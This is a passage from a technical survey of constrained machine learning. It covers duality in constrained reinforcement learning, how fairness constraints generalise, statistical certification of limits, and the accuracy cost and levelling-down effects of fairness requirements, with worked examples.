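In general, the constraint violation that remains with unlimited data is at most the closure-realisation gap, and the main risk exceeds the optimum by at most 4B/ξ times that gap, where B bounds the size of the losses and ξ is the margin by which a strictly feasible model satisfies the constraints. With B = 1, ξ = 0.1 and a gap of 1/4, the bound on the excess risk is 10, although the losses are at most 1 in size. The bound is therefore uninformative unless the gap is close to zero.

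These feasibility results depend on what Rahimi and colleagues call the empirical recovery condition. It requires that some kernel model reach the minimum of the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers, and that the models trained on samples approach such minimisers as the data grow. This assumption is strong because, when the closure-realisation gap is zero, it already implies that the constrained problem has solutions as close to optimal and feasible as desired.

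Their general test for the condition requires each input's part of the Lagrangian to rise at a definite rate as the prediction moves away from a single best one. That rules out ties, so the test works only where the gap is zero, and they had to check the example with a gap of 1/4 by hand. Even where the test applies, the error bound shrinks slowly under their growth schedule. Its largest term falls as 1/(ln n)², so going from a thousand samples to a million divides it by only about four.

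None of these theorems covers trained neural networks, and even for kernel models they assume that the learner finds the best multipliers and a global minimum of a non-convex Lagrangian. Rahimi and colleagues expect the approach to extend to other classes whose complexity one can control, but have not shown this. The augmented Lagrangian theory described earlier covers networks without splicing, but it relies on smoothness and curvature at the solution.

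### Agents that act over time

In reinforcement learning, an agent takes a series of actions and collects rewards. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. In a constrained problem, the goal is to find a policy that maximizes the expected total of one reward while keeping the expected totals of others above set levels. In each total, a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, for some γ below 1.

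Because the agent maximises, the relevant property is concavity, and these totals are not concave in the policy. Suppose a robot passes two junctions and earns 1 if it turns the same way at both. Always turning left earns 1, as does always turning right. Averaging the action probabilities of these two policies gives one that tosses a coin at each junction and earns only 1/2 on average.

The average fails at the second junction on the left, which only the left-turning policy reaches. If we weight each policy's action by how often that policy reaches the junction, the combined policy turns left there, turns right at the other second junction, and earns 1. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, build their proof on this idea. They describe a policy by its occupation measure, the discounted share of time the agent spends taking each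 action in each state. Every total reward is linear in these shares, and the average of two occupation measures is the occupation measure of some policy. The achievable totals therefore form a convex set, and the duality gap is zero if the rewards are bounded and some policy is strictly feasible. The proof requires policies that can choose actions at random, but it doesn't require splicing.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) concludes that constrained reinforcement learning is no harder than unconstrained reinforcement learning, apart from finding the multipliers. This holds for the optimal value, but policies with the same Lagrangian value can differ in whether they meet the constraints.

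Restricting the policies to those a network can represent reopens the gap, and small errors can accumulate. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step with γ = 0.99, and the network has at least a 0.0005 probability per step of making a mistake that ends all further reward. Even at that minimum, the discounted total falls from 100 to 95.3. Paternain and colleagues bound the loss by (B₀ + ‖λ‖₁B)ε/(1 − γ), where B₀ and B bound the rewards and ε is the largest total difference in action probabilities, in any state, between a policy and its network approximation. Here ε is 0.001, so without constraints the bound would be 0.1, below the actual loss of 4.7. The formula is correct for the discounted average reward per step, but they state it for the discounted total, which needs another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

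They also note that most policy networks output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance. Such a network cannot represent an equal chance of passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, because the mean of those two directions would point at the obstacle.

In their experiment, an agent on a grid with two bridges had to avoid the shorter, unsafe one with 99% probability. When they maximised the Lagrangian exactly at each multiplier update, the duality gap practically vanished. With a single gradient step per update, the gap shrank more slowly, but the agent still learned to take the safe bridge. Grouping the grid cells more coarsely widened the gap, and with the coarsest grouping the agent could not learn a successful policy.

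The result also assumes one fixed environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which one transition probability is known only to lie in a range, and each total reward is taken at its worst value over that range. The duality gap is positive in this example and disappears when the range shrinks to a single value. The main reward and the constraint can have different worst cases, so one occupation measure no longer describes both.

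## Testing whether the constraints hold on new data

A network that meets its limits on the training data can break them on new data, even if both come from the same population. When a constraint lowers accuracy, training usually leaves the constrained value exactly at its limit, because any slack could be used to reduce the main loss. On new data, chance alone then puts the measured value above the limit about half the time.

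Training also favours networks that happen to do well on the training data. Suppose 100 candidate networks each miss 6% of malignant tumours, and the training data contain 500 such tumours. On average, about 20 of the networks will appear to meet a 5% limit, although none of them does.

A large network can memorise the training sample. It then makes no training errors in any group, so every limit on error rates holds automatically and has no effect on training. Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) came close to this in *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, where they deliberately used a larger network than necessary on COMPAS. Without constraints, the network exceeded a limit on differences in true positive rates by 0.004 on training data and by 0.046 on test data. Adding the constraint in the usual way reduced the test violation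 to 0.038.

### How much data the theory requires

The definition of PACC learnability states what a constrained learner should achieve on new data. A class of functions is PACC learnable if, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1 and for all distributions, enough samples from each distribution yield a function that, with probability at least 1 − δ, satisfies three conditions:

- its main risk is at most P* + ε, where P* is the lowest main risk of any feasible function in the class;
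- each average constraint is at most cᵢ + ε;
- each pointwise limit holds on a set of inputs with probability at least 1 − ε.

Theorem 1 of Chamon and Ribeiro, the earlier result that classes learnable without constraints are also learnable with them, gives the number of samples. It is enough to solve the constrained problem on N samples from each distribution, where

N ≥ C(d + ln(1/δ))/ε².

Here C is an unspecified constant, and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The earlier example, in which the better of two models always fails an empirical constraint, undermines the claim about the main risk. The claim about average constraints still holds, because with this much data every function's sample average is within ε of its true risk.

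With d = 10 and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 5,200 samples, before multiplying by C. A constraint on one group needs that many members of the group, so if the group makes up 2% of the population, the full dataset needs about 260,000 people. Even with that much data, a model that meets a 5% limit on the sample could have a true rate of up to 10%. Reducing ε to 0.01 requires 25 times as much data.

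The bound is of no practical use for a large network. A typical network's VC dimension is at least comparable to its number of parameters, so a network with a million parameters would need about 400 million examples per group at ε = 0.05. Networks often do well on new data after training on far fewer examples, which the theorem doesn't explain.

Newer bounds depend on how much information the network retains about its training data instead of on the network's size. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) shows that a demographic parity gap measured in training carries over to the population if this information grows more slowly than the number of examples and no group is too small a share of the population.

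### Failures in trained networks

In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks*, Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues (2021) trained a network to detect five conditions in about 223,000 chest X-rays. They added fixed penalties meant to make it work equally well for men and women. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the network gives a random image with a condition a higher score than a random image without it.

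Without a fairness penalty, the average difference in AUC between the sexes was 0.002 on training images and 0.047 on test images. With a penalty on differences in error rates, the training difference was still 0.002, but the test difference rose to 0.087. The researchers concluded that fairness penalties can make a network less fair on new data.

The test set's 234 images are too few to support that conclusion. An AUC estimated from 15 images with a condition and 90 without it has a standard error of about 0.06. On about 45,000 validation images, the difference between the sexes was 0.007 with or without the penalty. The penalty therefore had no visible effect on new images, but there is little evidence that it did harm. The network did overfit, since its average AUC fell from about 0.95 in training to 0.75 or less on the validation images.

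Cherepanova and colleagues also applied the penalties to the validation images instead of the training images. The difference in AUC on the validation images rose slightly, to between 0.008 and 0.010. Overfitting can't explain this, because it would have made the difference on those images smaller. The penalties were evidently poor surrogates for the difference in AUC.

*Balancing Act* (Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues, 2023) tested stated limits, enforced with multipliers, on pruning. Pruning removes most of a network's weights and can lower accuracy much more for some groups than for others. The constraint allowed each group's accuracy to fall at most 2 or 3 percentage points more than overall accuracy. The table shows the most that any group's loss exceeded the overall loss, in percentage points, with and without the constraint.

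| Dataset and share of weights removed | Limit | Constrained, training | Constrained, test | Unconstrained, training | Unconstrained, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, 99% | 2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| UTKFace, 90% | 3 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 10.0 | 3.1 |
| UTKFace, 92.5% | 3 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 30.7 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 92.5% | 2 | 1.6 | 13.8 | 3.0 | 14.3 |

Constrained training met every limit on the training data, but on test data it was only slightly better than unconstrained training. In the third row, the constraint removed a 30.7-point excess, most of which had existed only on the training data. The original network had probably memorised the training images of small groups, and pruning erased what it had memorised. The original network had less accuracy to lose on new images.

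The CIFAR-100 result looks worst, but the groups are its 100 classes, and the test set has only 100 images of each. If exactly one of the two networks (original or pruned) is right on a quarter of the images, the measured excess for a class has a standard error of about 5 points, and the largest sampling error among the 100 classes averages about 12 points. A pruned network that treated every class alike could therefore show nearly the same test result. The training figure is also a poor guide, because the network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 64.8% of the test images.

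Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, trained networks on samples of different sizes from the COMPAS and Adult datasets. On COMPAS, the gap between training and test fairness was largest for small samples, and some fairness penalties made it twice as large as in unconstrained training. Their upper bound on this gap grows with 1/(n_A + 2) + 1/(n_B + 2), where n_A and n_B are the group sizes. For 1,000 people, this sum is 0.004 if the groups are equal in size and 0.011 if they are split 900 to 100.

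Based on the bound, Laakom and colleagues made each training batch half men and half women. With 2,500 COMPAS records, this reduced the difference between men's and women's average predictions on test data from 0.098 to 0.008 for one penalty, but only from 0.136 to 0.126 for another. They attribute the improvement to better generalisation. But overfitting should shrink with more data, and without balancing, the difference with the first penalty stayed near 0.1 as the sample grew from 250 to 2,500 records. Balanced batches probably made the penalty itself more effective.

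### Separate data for the multipliers

Cotter and colleagues address this by splitting the training data in two. One part is used to update the network, and the other to measure the constraints and update the multipliers. The second part influences the network only through the multipliers, one per constraint, so the network has little opportunity to memorise that part.

In the version they analyse, the algorithm rounds the multipliers to a finite grid. The first part of the data determines one network for each grid point, and the second part can only choose among those networks. For constraint losses between 0 and 1, every constraint's true value is then, with probability 1 − δ, within

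√[(m ln(10B/τ) + ln(2m/δ))/(2n)]

of its value on the second part. Here m is the number of constraints, n is the number of examples in the second part, B bounds the size of all the losses, and τ is the accuracy of the multiplier updates. With m = 4, n = 10,000, B = 1, τ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.04, whatever the size of the network.

This proof requires near-global minimisation of the training loss at each grid point, and it produces a randomised model. In their experiments, Cotter and colleagues used ordinary gradient updates, which do not guarantee near-global minimisation. They compared splitting the data with using all of it for both purposes, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

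| Dataset | Test violation, all data for both | Test violation, split data | Test error, all data for both | Test error, split data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.011 | 0.005 | 15.6% | 16.9% |
| COMPAS | 0.038 | 0.004 | 35.3% | 37.8% |
| Business listings | 0.073 | 0.072 | 22.2% | 22.1% |

Splitting the data reduced the violation on Adult and COMPAS but raised the error, at least partly because the network learned from half as much data. It did not help with the business listings, where training had not met the limits even on the data used to enforce them.

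Models can violate a limit by less on average and still violate it often. *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (2023) found that splitting the data only marginally increased how often models trained on Adult met a demographic parity limit on new data. This is plausible because a model that is exactly at its limit on the second part of the data can fall on either side of it on new data. The paper's own method calibrates the constraints so that the model meets them with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

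The simplest way to leave a margin is to train with a stricter limit than the real one. The multiplier estimates how much this will raise the training loss. But a network that has memorised the data used to enforce a limit will meet the stricter limit on that data too, so a margin works best when the limit is enforced on data separate from the training data.

Other methods make overfitting less likely. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023) proposes fine-tuning only the last layer for fairness, so far fewer parameters can adapt to the sample. *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (2026) derives an upper bound on the true unfairness and uses it during training, whereas most earlier work calculated such bounds only after training.

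Group-specific cut-offs chosen after training can also overfit. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) tested them in eight settings, including lending, healthcare and education. Five high-disparity exceptions to its general findings all reversed when the cut-offs were fitted on held-out data or groups had to meet a minimum size.

### Algorithms that may return no model

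With all of these methods, the developer still has to check whether the particular network that training produced meets its limits. Seldonian algorithms include this check and return nothing if the evidence is too weak. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) set out the idea in a preprint, and Thomas and colleagues published the framework in 2019. As *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains, the user states each requirement directly, as in other constrained training. A typical version works as follows:

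1. Divide the data into a training set and a test set.
2. Train one candidate model, using only the training set.
3. Calculate an upper confidence bound for each constrained quantity on the test set.
4. Return the candidate if every bound is within its limit. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

An organisation that receives no model can keep its existing system. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) gives two reasons why an algorithm may return no model: the requirements may conflict, or there may be too little data to confirm that a model meets them. An algorithm that never returned a model would never violate a constraint, so the paper includes a second goal that the probability of returning an acceptable model should approach 1 as the amount of data grows, whenever such a model exists.

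The probability that the algorithm returns a model that breaks a limit is at most δ, but the share of returned models that break it can be higher. Suppose 1,000 developers each test one candidate with δ = 0.05, and 900 of the candidates slightly exceed the limit. On average, up to 45 of those 900 may pass. If 45 do, and half of the 100 compliant candidates also pass, 45 of the 95 returned models break the limit. Good training still matters, because a model that passes the test is more likely to comply when most candidates do.

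### A worked test

Suppose the error rate in a group must be at most 5%. The developer tests the finished network on n members of the group whose data played no part in training or in choosing the network. Hoeffding's inequality says that for n independent observations between 0 and 1, the probability that their average falls below the true mean by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the margin for 95% confidence:

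t = √(ln 20/(2n)).

With 1,000 people, the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so the observed error rate must be at most about 1.1%, or 11 errors. The last column of the table uses the exact binomial distribution instead, which applies when each outcome is either right or wrong.

| People tested | Hoeffding margin | Highest passing rate, Hoeffding | Highest passing rate, binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
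| 1,000 | 3.9 points | 1.1% | 3.8% |
| 10,000 | 1.2 points | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 0.4 points | 4.6% | 4.9% |

The binomial test is less strict because it takes into account that low rates vary less between samples. If the true rate were 5%, a sample of 1,000 would contain 38 or fewer errors less than 5% of the time, so a network with 38 errors passes. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest variation that observations between 0 and 1 can have. It is still useful for testing language models with harm scores, which can take any value in that range.

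The choice of test strongly affects whether a good network passes. With 1,000 people and a 5% limit on the error rate, a network with a true error rate of 3% has about a 94% chance of passing the binomial test and almost no chance of passing the Hoeffding test. At a true rate of 4%, the chance of passing the binomial test falls to about 41%. A developer who wants to certify 5% with this sample size should therefore aim for about 3% in training.

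A network may be impossible to certify for a very small group. With fewer than 600 people, the Hoeffding margin is more than 5 points, so a network fails even if it makes no errors. With the binomial test, 59 people are enough to certify a network that makes no errors.

Testing a difference between groups takes more data because both rates are uncertain. Hoeffding's margin for a difference between two rates is √[(ln 20/2)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)]. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin is 5.5 points, so the test can't certify that the difference is at most 5 points even if the observed rates are identical. With 10,000, the margin falls to 1.7 points.

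### Many constraints and repeated attempts

Whether tests of many constraints need a correction depends on the claim. If the developer approves a network only when it passes every test, each test can use the full 5% significance level. A network that breaks a limit can be approved only if it passes the test for that limit, which happens at most 5% of the time.

A developer who wants to state which groups are safe, whatever the results for the others, needs to correct for the number of tests. Without a correction, if 100 groups were slightly over the limit, up to five would be wrongly certified on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error probability by the number of tests. For ten groups, it replaces ln 20 in the formula with ln 200. The Hoeffding margin then rises from 1.2 to 1.6 points with 10,000 people per group, and from 3.9 to 5.1 points with 1,000, which is too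 large to certify that any group's rate is below 5%.

Testing several networks and deploying one that passes also needs a correction, because a single false pass is enough to approve a bad network. If 20 networks each had a 5% chance of wrongly passing, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one wrongly passes would be 64%. For 100 saved networks, dividing the allowed error probability by 100 raises the margin with 10,000 people to 1.9 points. The developer can avoid the correction by using separate validation data to choose one network and then testing only that one.

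*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) takes the strictest approach. Its algorithm tests one candidate and returns nothing if that candidate fails. A developer could allow up to ten attempts by giving each one a tenth of the error probability, provided that the test reveals only whether a candidate passed. The developer would then try a new candidate only after all earlier ones had failed, so the test data could not influence the new candidate in any other way. If the developer also sees the error rates and uses them to adjust the next candidate, dividing the error probability this way is no longer enough.

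Losses can also accumulate over repeated releases if each new model is compared only with the current one. If every release may raise a group's error rate by one percentage point, ten releases could raise it by ten points, even if every test gave the right answer. *TAME* (2026) analyses this accumulation in systems that repeatedly improve themselves. A fixed limit, or comparison with the original model, prevents it.

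### When the population changes

All these tests assume that the test data come from the same distribution as the data the network is used on. Cherepanova and colleagues found that in face recognition, a seemingly small difference between the two can reverse a result. They trained a network to separate women's faces more clearly, because it recognised women less accurately than men. The difference in accuracy fell from 6.3 to 1.4 percentage points on new photographs of people in the training data, but rose from 4.2 to 8.1 points on photographs of people the network had never seen. The network would have passed a test on the first set of photographs despite being less fair to new users.

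Some changes affect only the mix of cases. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 1% of ordinary prompts and 21% of medical ones. If the share of medical prompts rises from 10% to 30%, the overall rate rises from 3% to 7%, although the chatbot has not changed. Separate certificates for the two types of prompt would remain valid, and the developer could calculate the new overall rate from them.

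Changes within a group are harder to handle because the old labels no longer show how often the model is right. *Available Guardrails* (2026) compares the two kinds of change for models that answer only when they are confident enough. In one experiment, the share of requests outside the model's scope rose to 30%, and the accuracy of the model's answers fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the data to match the new mix restored accuracy to 93.5%, but the model answered only 45.5% of the time. When the correct answers changed while the inputs stayed the same, reweighting could not help. At a shift of 5%, new labels restored accuracy to 91.3%, but the model answered only about half as often as before. At a shift of 10%, it stopped answering.

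A developer can allow in advance for a limited change in the data. If at most 2% of the cases in use come from an unknown source and the rest follow the tested distribution, the error rate can rise by at most 2 points. A certified limit of 3% then guarantees an error rate of at most 5% in use. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) extends this approach to group fairness by bounding the largest disparity over all distributions within a chosen distance of the sample. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, provide guarantees for a range of group compositions, so the developer does not need to know the exact composition in use. In both cases, the developer has to decide how large a change to allow for, which cannot be determined from the test data.

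Monitoring after release can detect changes that nobody anticipated, but often too late to protect the first people affected. In *Available Guardrails*, 2,000 checks detected a 2.5% change in the correct answers only 11.3% of the time. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* uses CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. The paper tests this only on a simulated change.

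Some constraints are also hard to monitor because the necessary labels are missing. A bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it can't check equal opportunity unless it grants some loans it would otherwise refuse.

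## What the constraint changed: comparison with unconstrained training

A network that meets its constraints on new data may have lost a lot of accuracy on the main task, or almost none. A developer can measure the loss by training a second network without the constraints, using the same data, architecture and amount of tuning, and comparing the two on held-out data. The comparison needs separate results for each group, because overall accuracy does not show which groups lost accuracy.

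### The price of a limit

Suppose a bank has 100 loan applicants in each of two groups, A and B. Stronger applicants have a 0.8 chance of repaying, and weaker ones have a 0.3 chance. Group A has 60 stronger and 40 weaker applicants, while group B has 30 stronger and 70 weaker. A decision is correct if the bank accepts someone who would repay or refuses someone who would not.

The most accurate rule accepts all the stronger applicants and refuses the rest. It is right about 80% of the people it accepts and 70% of those it refuses, which gives an overall accuracy of 74.5%. It accepts 60% of group A and 30% of group B, a difference of 30 points.

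If the difference may be at most 10 points, the bank could meet this limit by accepting 20 of the weaker applicants in B or refusing 20 of the stronger applicants in A. Refusing a weaker applicant in B is right with probability 0.7 and accepting one is right with probability 0.3, so each acceptance lowers the expected number of correct decisions by 0.4. Each refusal in A lowers it by 0.6.

| Rule | Accepted in A | Accepted in B | Accuracy in A | Accuracy in B | Overall accuracy |
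|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 60 | 30 | 76% | 73% | 74.5% |
| Accept 20 more of B | 60 | 50 | 76% | 65% | 70.5% |
| Refuse 20 more of A | 40 | 30 | 64% | 73% | 68.5% |

Accepting more of B reduces the difference with less loss of accuracy. It lowers accuracy by 4 points and the difference by 20 points, so the multiplier, which is the accuracy lost per point of reduction in the difference, is 0.2.

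The 20 extra borrowers each have a 0.3 chance of repaying, so on average 6 repay and 14 default. The 6 who repay get loans that the unconstrained rule would have denied them. The bank loses money on the other 14, and a default may leave those borrowers worse off than a refusal would have. The constraint counts all 20 acceptances equally. Nothing changes for group A, and the difference in accuracy between the groups grows from 3 points to 11.

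In *The cost of fairness in classification*, Menon and Williamson (2017) call the smallest loss of accuracy at each level of fairness the fairness frontier. The loss is zero when the unconstrained classifier already meets the limit, which in the bank example means any limit of 30 points or more. For limits on the difference in acceptance rates, they prove that the frontier is convex, so each further point cut from the difference lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before. In the bank example, each point lowers accuracy by the same amount, and exactly equal acceptance rates would lower it to 68.5%. The loss also depends on how closely the target is tied to group membership. If both groups had the same mix of stronger and weaker applicants, equal acceptance rates would not lower accuracy.

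### Shifted cut-offs

As in Agarwal and colleagues' method, the multiplier shifts each group's cut-off. Accepting rather than refusing someone with a chance p of repaying changes the error rate by (1 − 2p)/200. If the person is in group A, accepting them also raises the difference in acceptance rates by 1/100, which adds λ/100 to the Lagrangian. Accepting them therefore lowers the Lagrangian when p is above 0.5 + λ. In group B, accepting someone reduces the difference, so the cut-off is 0.5 − λ.

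With λ = 0.2, the cut-offs are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. The weaker applicants in B are exactly at their cut-off, so the Lagrangian is the same however many of them the bank accepts. The limit sets that number at 20. Such ties are rare when scores vary continuously.

Menon and Williamson prove in general that if the classifier knows each person's group, the best classifier under demographic parity uses the same probabilities as the unconstrained one, with a different constant cut-off for each group. For equal opportunity, the constraint multiplies each group's cut-off by a factor instead of adding to it.

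If the classifier does not know the group, the cut-off varies from person to person. In the notation of the bank example, it becomes

0.5 + 2λ(g(x) − 0.5),

where g(x) is the probability that someone with features x belongs to group A. With λ = 0.2, an applicant whose record suggests a 90% chance of belonging to A needs a repayment probability above 0.66. An applicant with a 10% chance needs only 0.34. The classifier therefore treats people differently according to how much they resemble members of each group, even though it never sees the group itself.

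These results assume that the true probabilities are known. A trained network only estimates them, and the constraint may change how accurate the estimates are.

### Prices in early experiments

In Chamon and Ribeiro's 2020 experiments on the Adult data, a pointwise constraint cut the share of a network's predictions that changed with the recorded gender from about 8% to 0.1%. A less strict constraint, which limited only the average change, cut it to 0.2%.

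After training, almost 96% of the multipliers were zero. Relaxing the limit slightly for any of those people would not have lowered the main loss, so the constraint raised the loss only through its limits on the other 4%. People with master's degrees, like the groups mentioned earlier, were over-represented among those with the largest multipliers. A large multiplier means that the limit on a person's prediction conflicts strongly with the main task, not that the network treated that person badly. On COMPAS, similar constraints lowered accuracy from 69.4% to 67.9%.

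Accuracy on unaltered images fell more for FMNIST, a dataset of clothing images. Limiting the loss under attacks of size 0.04 lowered it from 93.5% to 88%, but raised accuracy under those attacks from zero to 85%. When the attack size doubled to 0.08, accuracy under attack fell to 9%.

Training against larger attacks, of size 0.1, lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 84.6%. When Chamon and Ribeiro then drew the attack sizes at random, with a mean of about 0.07, the network reached almost 87% on unaltered images and still classified 67% correctly under attacks of size 0.12. How a developer writes the robustness requirement can evidently matter as much as how strict it is.

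### Separating the price from other differences

The fairness frontier is a property of the problem, but the measured difference between two trained networks also reflects tuning, chance and optimiser failures. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt found that some fairness methods produced models with higher test accuracy than unconstrained models of the same type. One possible reason is that the fairness methods used far more computation. The method of Agarwal and colleagues, for instance, took about ten times as long to train as its unconstrained counterpart.

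A weak baseline makes the performance lost to a constraint look smaller than it is. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, found that the choice of optimiser and pretrained weights affected both accuracy and the differences between groups. After they carefully tuned ordinary training, most specialised fairness methods did not clearly outperform it. A developer who tunes only the constrained network may therefore credit the constraint with an improvement that tuning alone would have produced.

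Random variation can also look like harm to a subgroup. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, found that in 69.9% of cases where a fairness method reduced a difference between races or sexes by at least one point, it also worsened a measure that combined race and sex. But the same thing happened in 55.0% of cases when Tomar compared pairs of unconstrained models that differed only in their random seed, which also changed the sampled data. A developer should therefore train each network with several seeds and compare the effect of the constraint with the variation between unconstrained runs.

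### Can cut-offs replace constrained training?

If the best constrained classifier is the unconstrained one with shifted cut-offs, it may be enough to train without constraints and adjust the cut-offs afterwards. Cruz and Hardt found that this approach matches or beats other fairness methods. They trained 1,000 models on each of five Census prediction tasks, using 50 random settings for each of 20 combinations of model type and fairness method. Further experiments, including one on medical survey data, brought the total to 11,000 models.

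Earlier comparisons often required exactly equal error rates from cut-offs but only roughly equal ones from other methods. They also compared methods whose underlying scores were not equally accurate. Cruz and Hardt corrected the first problem with a linear programme that finds the best cut-offs for any permitted difference in error rates.

They corrected the second by "unprocessing" each model, choosing the group cut-offs that make it as accurate as possible with no fairness limit. Suppose a constrained model reaches 71% accuracy in the bank example, compared with 70.5% for the shifted cut-offs. If unprocessing raises its accuracy to 76%, its underlying scores are better than those of the unconstrained model, which reached 74.5%. Its advantage then comes from its better scores, and shifting the cut-offs on those scores might give more than 71% accuracy.

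On every task, the winning cut-offs came from the model with the highest unprocessed accuracy. This is strong evidence against constrained training for tabular data when the group is known. But on three of the five tasks, a fairness method had produced that model. Such methods can produce good scores, even if the decisions they make don't use those scores in the best way.

The theory behind the result requires scores close to the true probabilities. The best models all used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and works very well on tabular data. Cruz and Hardt did not test networks trained by alternating gradient updates of the parameters and multipliers.

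Later results mostly support the emphasis on the underlying scores. *Explainable post-training bias mitigation with distribution-based fairness metrics* (2025) compared networks trained with a fairness penalty to a boosted-tree model adjusted after training by several methods. On Adult, the networks did worse because even the best of them was much less accurate than the trees. On a bank marketing dataset, where the accuracy gap was smaller, the networks beat several of the adjustment methods. On COMPAS, the two approaches performed similarly.

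In *Where to Intervene?* (2026), adjustment after training also worked better than training-time methods on imperfect data. The paper used synthetic records containing random noise to protect people's privacy, and this noise made the training-time methods less reliable. The result held even when the adjustment methods used privacy-protected data instead of real data for calibration.

Adjusting cut-offs can still do harm. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, adjusting them reduced the difference in acceptance rates in 9 of 14 cases where the difference started above 20 points, but increased it in three of the four cases where it started below 5 points. A developer should therefore measure the difference in the unconstrained model first and leave the cut-offs alone if it is already small.

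Exact equality can also require random decisions, because there may be no pair of fixed cut-offs that gives both groups the same error rates. The software in that study made some decisions at random, so identical runs gave different results until the author fixed the random seed. Allowing a small difference in error rates can remove the need for randomness, as Cruz and Hardt illustrate with a limit of 5 points.

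Combining fairness training with later adjustment of a model's outputs brings little benefit. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) trained models with a fairness method until the disparity dropped below a set level, then adjusted their outputs. The results generally fell between those of the two methods used alone.

### Levelling down

The difference between groups can shrink without any group benefiting. Levelling down means meeting a fairness requirement by making some group worse off and no group better off.

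A small change to the bank example produces it. Suppose a bad loan costs the bank twice as much as refusing a good customer. The unconstrained rule stays the same, but accepting a weaker applicant in B now costs 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 = 1.1, while refusing a stronger applicant in A costs 0.8 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The cheapest way to meet the 10-point limit is therefore to refuse 20 of the stronger applicants in A, without giving any additional loans to applicants in B.

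*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) attributes levelling down to requiring equality while maximising accuracy. A requirement that two rates be equal does not specify which rate should move, so the optimiser makes whichever change loses the least accuracy. A further constraint can rule out the unwanted change. If the total number of loans must not fall, the solution that loses the least accuracy is to refuse 10 more people in A and accept 10 more in B. If the number of loans to A must not fall either, the bank has to accept 20 more people in B.

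*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulated an online advertising platform that had to show men and women the same number of high-stakes ads. When competition between advertisers affected the two groups differently enough, the platform did best by showing fewer of these ads to men and no more to women. Requiring it to show as many ads as before prevented this.

Meta changed its ad delivery system under a legal settlement. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested the new system with real ads and found that it reduced the disparities that the settlement measures. The new system also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. The settlement's compliance measures do not require Meta to prevent such a drop.

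In image classifiers, a fairness method can make every group worse off. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (*Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, 2022) tested existing methods on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. On average over 13 labels such as "eyeglasses", the methods made error rates more equal between men and women but lowered accuracy for both.

They attribute this to memorisation, which, as described earlier, means that a limit on training errors has no effect. The difference in error rates on new images then depends on how well the network generalises to each group. Anything that makes the network worse overall can still shrink this difference, since random guessing gives both groups the same error rates. The memorisation argument does not apply to demographic parity, because even a perfect classifier can violate it.

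These experiments used penalties, resampling, adversarial training and similar techniques. None of them enforced a stated limit with multipliers, so they give only indirect evidence about constrained training. But the explanation applies to any limit on error rates that a developer enforces only on memorised data.

Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging a model by the accuracy of its worst-served group and collecting more data for that group. In place of new data, they generated extra training images by blending similar faces. With 10,000 original images, their method raised the worst-served group's accuracy from 85.7% to 85.9% and slightly raised overall accuracy. The difference in true positive rates between men and women grew from 23.2 to 25.0 points, so a developer who looked only at that difference would have rejected the new model even though it was better for both groups.

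A trade-off appeared when people were divided by both gender and the correct label. With 160,000 images, targeting the extra images at the worst-served of these four groups raised its accuracy from 61.7% to 68.1%, but overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%. The method used held-out data to choose which group to target, much as constrained training can use separate data to set the multipliers that give a violated constraint more weight.

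Tan and colleagues repeated this kind of comparison in 2026 on seven image datasets with more careful tuning. They chose each method's settings to favour models that met a no-harm criterion on validation data, meaning that no group's risk was higher than under ordinary training. Even so, a penalty on the difference between groups left both groups worse off on the test data in five of the seven datasets. On CelebA, the penalty reduced the difference in accuracy from 6.8 to 5.9 points, but the worse-served group's accuracy also fell, from 83.8% to 83.2%.

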